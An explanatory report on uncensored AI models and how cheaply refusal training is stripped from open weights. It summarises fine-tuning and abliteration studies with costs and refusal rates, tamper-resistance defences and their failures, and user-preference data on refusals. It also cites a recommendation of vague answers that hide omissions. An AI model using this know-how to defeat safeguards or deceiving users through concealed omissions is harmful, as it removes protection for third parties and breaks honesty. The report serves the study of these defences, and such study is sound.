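# Demand for unrestricted AI models and the cheap removal of safeguards from open weights

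## The claim about market pressure, and the terms needed to test it

An uncensored model is an AI model whose publisher says it refuses few or no requests. It answers requests that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would normally decline. Many uncensored models start as ordinary models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, which put them online for anyone to download. Other people then remove the refusals and upload the altered versions.

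Removing safeguards from open weights bears on an older claim in AI safety, the market-pressure claim: competition for users makes developers weaken safety measures that users find burdensome. If this claim is right, safeguards that irritate customers will tend to disappear, even if they protect other people well.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, likens the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Developers set the weights by training the model, first to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text. This produces a base model, which continues a document fluently but is awkward to use because it hasn't been trained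 to help. Given a question, it may write more questions.

Assistant training makes the model follow instructions and answer helpfully. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that circulated in January 2023, when Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, lists the usual steps. The developer collects prompts and good example answers and trains the model on them. People then compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. This process took OpenAI about nine months with GPT-3, and about three months by the time Leike wrote the post.

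Safety training is the part of assistant training that teaches a model to decline requests its developer judges harmful. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines. WYSU reports that models still answer some harmful requests, while users complain that they refuse innocuous ones. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a restricted model to answer what it would normally refuse. A jailbreak doesn't change the model itself.

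Safeguard removal, by contrast, is a lasting change to the weights that makes the model stop refusing. It is possible because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so whoever holds the weights can alter them. One way is to train the model further. Another is abliteration, which edits the weights without retraining to suppress the internal signal that leads to refusal. People also upload many repackaged copies of existing models, compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers, and anyone counting uncensored models has to allow for these.

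### Closed services and downloadable models

The developer of a closed service keeps the model's weights on its own computers, and users reach the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. A developer of open weights publishes the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among the main open-weight families, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Researchers still disagree about how much of the training process an open-source developer must disclose, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The distinction between open weights and open source hardly matters for removing refusals, because the weights are enough to do it.

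How much control the developer keeps matters more. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of Anthropic, a closed developer that uses automated systems to screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Downloaded models come with no such filters, and their developers cannot revoke access or see what anyone is asking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a closed developer can also repair a model after someone finds a jailbreak, while nobody can recall open weights. The same article adds that closed models are far from secure. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

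Refusal training is one barrier among several in a closed service, but it is often the only one in a downloaded model. Developers offer external filters for open models, but the person running the model decides whether to install them. For example, the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images against written rules.

The same model can reach users both as downloadable weights and through a hosted service. Scientific American notes that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access after releasing its weights. When people use Kimi through Moonshot's own app, the company can filter, monitor and cut off their access, much as OpenAI can with ChatGPT.

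### The claim and the opposite expectation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the argument behind the market-pressure claim since 2016. He first applied it to systems far more powerful than the chatbots of the time. Developers might all agree to hold such systems back for safety, but any one of them could gain an economic advantage by not fully complying, and a few who did this might soon overtake the majority who kept the agreement. So safe AI has to be nearly as cheap and capable as unsafe AI, or the unsafe kind will displace it.

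The difference is usually called the "alignment tax". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. The idea came from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Christiano popularised it in a 2019 talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes his definition from the talk, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises the two responses Christiano saw, which are to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them singly or helping them to coordinate, and to reduce it through technical work. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model with assistant training, described the commercial worry that a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable", a line Wiktionary also quotes.

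Leike divides the alignment tax into three kinds. Development taxes are the labour and computing that go into alignment work, which Leike roughly guessed at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT. Time-to-deployment taxes are the months of delay. The performance tax, the only one users see directly, arises when the aligned model does worse at something they care about. Leike proposes to measure it in computing power, so that if the aligned model needs T% more computation per answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. If the aligned model has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to generate four answers on one task in ten, the tax is 30% (Leike says 40%, apparently counting all four answers rather than the three extra ones).

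This measure works badly for refusals. When a model firmly declines a request, running it again seldom helps, so the tax on that request is close to total, while the tax on the great majority of requests is zero. The average over all requests could look trivial even though a minority of users run into refusals every day.

Leike uses the performance tax to derive the form of the market-pressure claim most relevant to chatbots. If several companies sell models of similar ability and one model has a performance tax on some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to a competitor. Switching between APIs is easy, so Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and had less adoption. Leike called this only a correlation, and it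 is a weak one because the products differed in other ways, including that Stable Diffusion was free to download.

Leike also gives a reason not to treat all alignment work as a burden on users. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion, even when the larger model's prompt included worked examples. Assistant training had a negative tax because customers wanted it. Leike adds that this result left out content restrictions, which might impose a tax if the model refuses legitimate requests. So a user who seeks out an uncensored model may still very much want assistant training, and usually gets it, because people who remove refusals try to leave the rest of the model intact.

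The argument still comes up in policy debates. *When guardrails go wrong*, a 2026 letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI. Sacks objects to limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform: "We're only making ourselves less competitive."

By contrast, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the standard economic argument that companies can benefit from making safe products. If customers know how safe a product is, and care, they will avoid an unsafe one or pay less for it. Selling unsafe products also damages a company's reputation and invites lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has selfish reasons to invest in safety.

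Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, doubted that these incentives would be strong enough for AI. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, and developers have trouble measuring it themselves. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Competition weakens the incentives further if coming first is much more profitable than coming second, because a company can then gain by moving money from safety to speed, and its rivals have reason to follow. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues find it most plausible that this is because regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

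This race has a different mechanism from the one Leike describes. In the race, companies skip safety work because it takes time and money, and customers may never notice. Leike describes a market in which customers notice the safeguard and go elsewhere. Evidence about refusals is relevant to Leike's mechanism, but it is of little use for judging whether companies drop safety tests to ship sooner.

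A model that declines to explain bomb-making protects people other than the user who asked, and Askell and colleagues expect market incentives to be weakest for this kind of protection. But businesses are customers too. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website may well want it to refuse more requests than visitors would like, and a developer facing a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice also has reason to prefer more refusals.

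### Refusals as a test case, and the four links

Refusals are a natural place to look for market pressure because users meet them directly, in the middle of a conversation, whereas most safety testing happens out of their sight. Open weights also let users act on their dislike, at little cost, by removing the refusals or downloading a model from someone who has. And researchers can compare one model with and without its refusals, which is much cleaner than comparing two rival products. (Whether refusals can stand for alignment as a whole is a separate matter.)

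The market-pressure claim depends on four links, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Users feel the safeguard as a cost | Users rate refusals poorly, or pay or take trouble to avoid them | Users rarely meet refusals, or prefer a model that has them |
| **B.** A nearly equal substitute without it is cheap | People remove refusals for little money, and the altered model stays about as capable | Removal damages the model, or unrestricted models lag far behind closed services |
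| **C.** Many users move to it | Unrestricted models take a substantial share of use, or users leave a product when its rules tighten | Use stays in a small niche, or people move for other reasons, such as price or privacy |
| **D.** Developers loosen safeguards in response | Developers relax their rules after losing users, or for fear of it, and give that as the reason | Developers keep their rules despite losses, or relax them for other reasons |

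Link A is harder to establish than one would expect from the number of complaints. A user can resent having a harmless question refused and still want the model to refuse a stranger's dangerous one. Complaints about refusals that the developer never intended are evidence that the safeguards are poorly targeted, and a developer can target them more precisely without giving up any protection.

The word "nearly" in link B needs care. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes how good a system is (performance), how expensive it is (cost) and how soon it is ready (date). Open-weights models do very well on cost. Amodei (2026), who heads the closed developer Anthropic, concedes in *Our position on open-weights models* that they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. They trail closed models on performance and date. *Media Monitor* reports that the top eight models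 on one widely used leaderboard were all closed in October 2026, with open models a few months behind; the International AI Safety Report, which WYSU cites, puts the gap at less than a year. An uncensored model could therefore match the open model it came from almost exactly and still be a poor substitute for the best closed service. That might not matter to someone writing fiction, but it probably would to a programmer who needs the strongest model available.

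Link C is about people, but model files are easiest to count, and they are a poor measure of use. One enthusiast can upload dozens of models that hardly anyone runs, and the developer has no record of use on private computers. People may also choose a downloaded model for privacy or to avoid subscription fees. The best comparison is therefore between an uncensored model and the ordinary version of the same model, since both offer those advantages. If Leike was right that a 10% tax can drive customers away, many people should switch to unrestricted models wherever refusals are common and a good substitute exists.

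Link D is hard to test because a developer may relax its rules for several reasons: users were leaving, politicians objected to the rules, or the developer came to think them mistaken. It may also act before anyone leaves, in which case link C would look weak even though the pressure was real. Cheap removal of safeguards could even reduce the pressure on closed services. If the users who most dislike refusals can get an uncensored model elsewhere, those who stay with a closed service mind refusals least, and its developer has less reason to change anything.

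## Experiments on what it costs to remove refusals, and to prevent removal

Link B of the market-pressure claim is that a nearly equal substitute without the safeguard is cheap. It is the easiest of the four links to test in a laboratory. Researchers remove the refusals from an open-weight model and record the cost. Before and after the removal, they count how many harmful requests the model declines and run ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

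### The falling price, 2023 to 2024

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 after extensive safety training. Within months, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the refusals from the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. This took less than $200 and one GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI models. Of 783 harmful requests that the team assembled, the original 70-billion-weight model declined 618 and the altered one declined 3. The model's scores did not fall on either of two benchmarks: MMLU went from 0.62 to 0.63, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 0.82 to 0.83.

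The BadLlama paper, by Pranav Gade and the same three researchers, did the same for only the 13-billion-weight version. Other groups got similar results at about the same time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this work and notes that Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues removed safeguards from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, though a developer can screen or shut down such a service.

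Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fewer than a hundred examples can be enough. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 grade the answers, and measured the share that received the worst grade. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 chat model on ten harmful examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred examples raised it to 80%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, ten examples raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data didn't prevent this. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a later method that needs only a single prompt.

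Qi and colleagues also found that people can weaken refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned the same two models on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, as a business might when adapting a model. The share of harmful answers rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19% for Llama 2, and from about 5% to between 24% and 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Fine-tuning on harmless data still weakens refusals in newer models, though the effect depends on the data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models. One general collection of instructions weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tunes that used it, and the share of harmful requests answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on a narrow task usually changed that share by only a few points. Some people who run a model with weakened refusals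 may therefore never have wanted one, and their use isn't evidence that users dislike refusals.

By 2024, removing a model's refusals had become very cheap. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed them from Llama 3, then among the best open-weight models. Standard methods took 5 minutes and under $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight version, and 45 minutes and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Newer methods cut the times to about 1 minute for the smaller version and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov estimates that the same job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The altered models lost very little on standard benchmarks, and they answered harmful requests about as often as models subjected to the best jailbreaks. Volkov cautions that this measure counts any attempt to reply, however poor.

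Only one person has to pay this small sum, because the result of Volkov's fine-tuning fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone else can add to their own copy of the model. Twenty days after Meta released Llama 3, someone published a good version of the 70-billion-weight model without refusals.

Training such a model costs vastly more. Meta reported that pretraining the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 took about 1.7 million GPU-hours. Volkov's figures imply that renting a GPU of the same type cost at most about $3.30 an hour. At a more cautious $2 an hour, the pretraining would come to:

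1.7 million hours × $2 = $3.4 million

Removing the refusals for $200 costs 1/17,000 as much as the $3.4 million training. Volkov's price of $2.50 for a model of the same size is less than a millionth of the training cost. The $3.4 million leaves out salaries, data, failed attempts and all of the assistant training, so the real gap is wider. Training cost is the right comparison for link B because someone who wanted an equally capable model without refusals, and couldn't remove them, would have to train one.

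### Why removal is cheap

Developers add safety training to a model that already has nearly all of its knowledge. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of the same name, describes how the company did this. Meta collected prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and trained the model on safe replies to them. It built a separate reward model that scored answers for safety. It also had the model answer with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. These methods teach the model how to respond to certain requests and are not meant to erase what it learned in earlier training.

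Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but Qi and colleagues undid much of it with a hundred or fewer. They concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety, and that these are separate from the weights its usefulness depends on. Newer models may spread safety across more of their weights. Other research suggests that safety training sometimes affects little more than the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply, so a model that starts to answer a harmful request tends to continue.

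*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, gave a more specific explanation. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers. The researchers found one pattern that accompanies refusal. Chat models normally declined nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but largely stopped declining when the researchers suppressed the pattern. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless instructions too. Young reports that this held across 13 chat models. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by editing the weights. The model keeps most of its abilities because the rest of it depends little on the pattern.

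Later research found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that the model lacks some ability or that the question is unclear. Each kind has its own direction, and after the researchers suppressed these directions, several components of refusal remained. This may partly explain why simple edits often leave some refusals. But strengthening or weakening any of the directions had much the same overall effect on how often the model refused, so removing refusals doesn't require a separate edit for each kind.

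*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* finds that even after fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a simple classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activations. The model still detects harm, but it has lost the connection between detecting harm and refusing, which is easy to break.

### Automated tools, and what users lose

By late 2025, several free programs could abliterate a model automatically, which made it easier to publish uncensored models in large numbers. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four of these programs on 16 models with 7 to 15 billion weights. The most thorough program, which tries many settings and keeps the best, took 33 to 109 minutes per model. The simpler ones took roughly 2 to 20 minutes. At the GPU price implied by Volkov's figures, the slowest run would cost about $6.

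Young tested eight models after treatment by the thorough program, and they still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. Effects on ability also varied. A Mistral model's benchmark scores barely changed, while a DeepSeek model fell from 49.4% to 49.0% on MMLU and from 44.6% to 40.1% on GSM8K. The worst case was Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model whose GSM8K score dropped from 70.9% to 52.1%. A simpler program left the same model at 72.4%, so the damage isn't inevitable. However, the simpler program may have preserved mathematical ability partly by removing fewer refusals, and the main results don't report how many remained after its use.

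A year later, Young tested whether newer models are harder to strip of refusals, as the developer of one removal method had reported. The 2026 study used five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer, and gave every removal method the same search budget. An automatic judge determined which of 972 harmful requests each model refused. The table shows the share of requests each model refused before removal, and the lowest share after any of the main removal methods was applied.

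| Older model | Before → after | Newer model | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% → 3.9% | Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% → 26.6% | Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% → 3.6% | Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7% → 3.7% | Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% → 4.7% | Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% → 18.0% |

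The newer models were not consistently harder to strip of refusals, and much depended on the method. One method left 3.6% of refusals in the older OLMo model and 65% in the newer one, while another left 13.3% and 10.8%. Small differences in the table mean little, because repeating the procedure on the smallest pair changed the result by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Picking the best method after seeing the results makes removal look somewhat more effective, but a user can also try several methods and keep the best result. Young's budget was modest, and half of the eight publicly available abliterated versions that Young tested refused less than the best version from the study.

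Capability losses were small. Across the 42 altered models, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. However, a modified method that Young tried on Gemma 4 removed more refusals than the original method but lowered the score by 21.4 points. Of the 42 altered models, 41 also refused significantly fewer harmless requests, which may be the more interesting result for users who complain about refusals.

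These models are small by the standards of 2026, but abliteration also works on much larger ones. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports an edit of a model with 320 billion weights. Before the edit, the model declined at least 92% of requests on six of seven harmful test sets, and 51% on the seventh, which contains many questions that are merely sensitive. Afterwards it declined between 8% and 48%, depending on the test set, with no large loss of ability. The edit was incomplete, but out of 799 requests, 546 changed from a refusal to no refusal, and only two changed in the opposite direction.

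Most users download a model that someone else has edited, perhaps with less care than a researcher would take. In a 2026 measurement of one widely downloaded abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B, the MMLU score fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.8%. But the score on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answers are false, fell from 40.3% to 34.5% under one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% under another. Arditi and colleagues had noticed the same weakness. The benchmark may cover topics close to those that models refuse, or the edit may have made the model more likely to agree with common beliefs. The model's publisher called the edit crude, so a more careful one might do less damage. A user would probably not notice the loss in ordinary conversation.

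These refusal rates depend on how researchers detect a refusal. The simplest method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot", but this can miscount an answer that includes a warning as a refusal. In Young's 2025 comparison, phrase searching classified 72.2% of replies to one set of harmful prompts as non-refusals, while a trained classifier put the figure at 95.7%. In the 2026 study, the two methods agreed on average but differed by 7 points for a typical model.

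A model that answers more requests isn't necessarily more able to help with them. In the 2026 study, a classifier judged about three quarters of the non-refusals to be harmful. Young also cites a test in which removing refusals raised the share of unsafe requests a model complied with from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. This limits both the danger from a weak model and what its user gains, since a model that writes poor fiction will still write poor fiction when it refuses less.

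Link B therefore holds well for anyone already content with an open-weight model. The version without refusals costs almost nothing and is usually about as good as the original, though both trail the best closed services.

### Attempts to make refusals harder to remove

A developer who wants to publish weights and still limit misuse can try to make the refusals harder to remove. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method for this called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights so that such attempts tend to fail.

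Researchers measure the strength of these defences by how many training steps, or small updates to the weights, they withstand. Qi and colleagues undermined Llama 2 in five steps using ten examples. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

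Hossain and colleagues then ran the broadest test so far. They took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had published defences, including TAR. They attacked each model in nine ways and searched for the settings that worked best. To rule out attacks that wreck the model, they counted only results where it lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher grades for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. All 21 models scored above 0.74. In smaller experiments, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93, so their larger size did not protect them.

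TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 but made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR version of Llama 3 8B scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. In Leike's terms, this is a heavy performance tax, and it affects every user, including the great majority who rarely meet a refusal. Two other defences cut the scores of Llama models to below 0.10 and still failed to stop the attacks.

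Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After this attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness was 0.07 with one of them, Booster, and 0.56 without it. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences that Hossain and colleagues tuned in this way kept any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Such defences might therefore be useful against accidental weakening, of the kind Qi and colleagues found, but they don't stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

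Defences designed specifically against abliteration look better at first. Young's 2026 study reviews several. One is to train the model while suppressing its refusal signal, which cut abliteration's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Another is to train the model to give longer refusals, which spreads the signal over more of the reply. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models.

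People who want to remove refusals can choose their method after seeing the defence. Young cites a test of defences built to resist fine-tuning, in which repeated attempts at abliteration succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% with no defence. Conversely, Hossain and colleagues used other kinds of tampering to break a model whose defence simulates abliteration during training.

*Fool's Gold* proposes to accept the loss of refusals and protect the content of the answers instead. This is possible because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a defence can still act on the representation of harmfulness after someone has removed the refusals. Young describes a defence of this type, which makes most answers to hazardous requests false. Someone who removed the refusals would get a model that complied with these requests but gave unreliable instructions. People who wanted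 the model for fiction or blunt advice would lose little, provided that it gave false answers only on hazardous topics.

### Limiting what the model knows

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

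Filtering the training data has produced the most promising result on protecting open weights, but it only keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model and leaves refusals as easy to remove as before. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't fix models that are already public. It works only for subjects that a developer can separate from the rest of the data. Much of what models refuse, such as sexual fiction, insults or medical advice, draws on general knowledge and language skills that every useful model needs. An uncensored model with virology filtered out could be just as attractive to most people who want one.

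When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025, it assumed that people would remove the safeguards. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological and cybersecurity tasks that could cause serious harm. It gave the model web browsing for the biology tasks, and for cybersecurity it used contests in which players break into practice systems. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company classed as high risk.

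This study tested whether gpt-oss would be acceptably safe after someone had defeated its safeguards. It added no protection to the refusals and did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities. The result applies only to gpt-oss and to the methods available in 2025. Open models have improved a great deal since then, and each stronger one would need its own test.

Few developers publish tests like this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that large developers have begun to use tamper resistance and data filtering in released models, but that researchers still struggle to measure how robust these safeguards are.

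Some developers now plan for this problem when they decide what to publish. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that recently released two open-weight models called Inkling, describes its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company tests its models before release and is studying whether it can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It also favours releasing models in stages, so that defenders have time to prepare before the weights become permanently public.

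## Preference tests and surveys of how users judge refusals

Cheap removal of refusals matters to the market-pressure claim only if users want the refusals gone (link A). When researchers have people choose between responses or rate them, people strongly disfavor refusals, but in opinion polls large majorities want limits on what AI tools will do.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used 57,477 of these comparisons to measure how refusing affects a model's chance of winning the vote. He kept the 49,938 in which the visitor voted after a single prompt, because in longer conversations the visitor might have been trying to get around a refusal.

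Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. In an ethical refusal, the model declines on legal, moral or safety grounds. In a technical refusal, it lacks the ability or information to answer, for example when someone asks for today's gold price. A disclaimer is an answer that attempts the task but includes a warning. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back to test it. Its mistakes probably make the categories look more alike than they are.

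| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. After controlling for which models were competing, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The losses therefore aren't only due to weaker models refusing more. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical refusal as a limit of the system but may take an ethical one as a judgement on themselves.

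Voters were much more tolerant of an answer with a warning than of a refusal. Answers with ethical disclaimers won 27% of their contests with ordinary answers. Longer ethical refusals did better than shorter ones, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

Part of the penalty for refusing may come from models refusing harmless requests. Pasch ran the prompts that drew ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged only 30% of them. The rest included requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, so voters may be slightly more forgiving when a request looks harmful. But the difference could also arise if both models were more likely to refuse the same prompt when it was flagged, because a refusal wins more often against another refusal than against an answer.

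The votes can't be used to estimate lost customers. A visitor who votes against a refusal doesn't have to pay for the winning model or keep using it. Visitors also see the refusal next to a rival's answer, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Pasch notes that visitors choose to take part and may not represent users in general. Some presumably write provocative prompts just to see what the models will do.

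Ethical refusals were also rare. If a model refused on ethical grounds as often as the average in this sample, and each refusal cost it 37 points, its overall win rate would fall by only about one point:

2.7% of answers × 37 points ≈ 1 point

The loss would be much greater for someone whose requests are often refused. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site to model competition for such users. They estimate that strict refusals by the better, proprietary models let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same rules, the proprietary models could gain market share. These market shares are simulated from votes rather than from customers' choices of product.

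### Human votes and AI judges

Developers often use AI models instead of people to compare answers when testing and training models. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena pairs that people had judged. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among people.

These win rates exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges declared fewer ties than people did and so gave more wins to every type of answer. In Pasch's regressions, which allow a better comparison, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. (The human figure differs from the earlier 37 because this analysis didn't control for which model gave the answer.) A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both human voters and GPT-4o,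 and by 29 with Llama. The AI judges were therefore more lenient than people only towards ethical refusals. Pasch attributes this to developers having trained both judges to treat such refusals as good behaviour.

A developer that relies on AI judges may therefore underestimate how much its refusals annoy people and train its models to refuse more than users would like. This would weaken the effect described by the market-pressure claim. A developer that wants to do well in human votes has an incentive to refuse less.

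### Experiments on the wording of refusals

Arena votes don't show why someone preferred an answer. Researchers can investigate this in an experiment by holding the question fixed and varying the reply. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 480 people in the United States each saw eight exchanges. Each exchange began with a neutral question, such as how to make fire without matches, and a motive for the participant to adopt, either harmless (preparing for a camping trip) or malicious (planning to destroy evidence). Participants then rated one of five kinds of reply on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below were calculated from the published regression coefficients.

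| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Vague, partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a safer suggestion | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The vague answer gave general information without any notice that something had been left out. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach because it cut the negative effect of a flat refusal by more than half on most measures. It is also less honest, yet participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal that included a reason, presumably because they couldn't tell what was missing. In real use, someone who relied on the answer might discover the omission later and be more annoyed.

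Participants' motives made surprisingly little difference. The coefficients imply that participants rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when their motive was malicious than when it was harmless. With a malicious motive, they still rated a full answer about 1.7 points more appropriate than a flat refusal. But participants were role-playing, and the questions, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, were so innocuous that a refusal would have prevented little harm. The results apply best to borderline requests and don't show that people want a chatbot to help with openly dangerous ones.

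Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals unrelated to ethics. In February 2026 they showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with a mix of true and false answers. Most participants also saw two or four refusals, in which the AI said it was unable to answer. For some participants, the AI added that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

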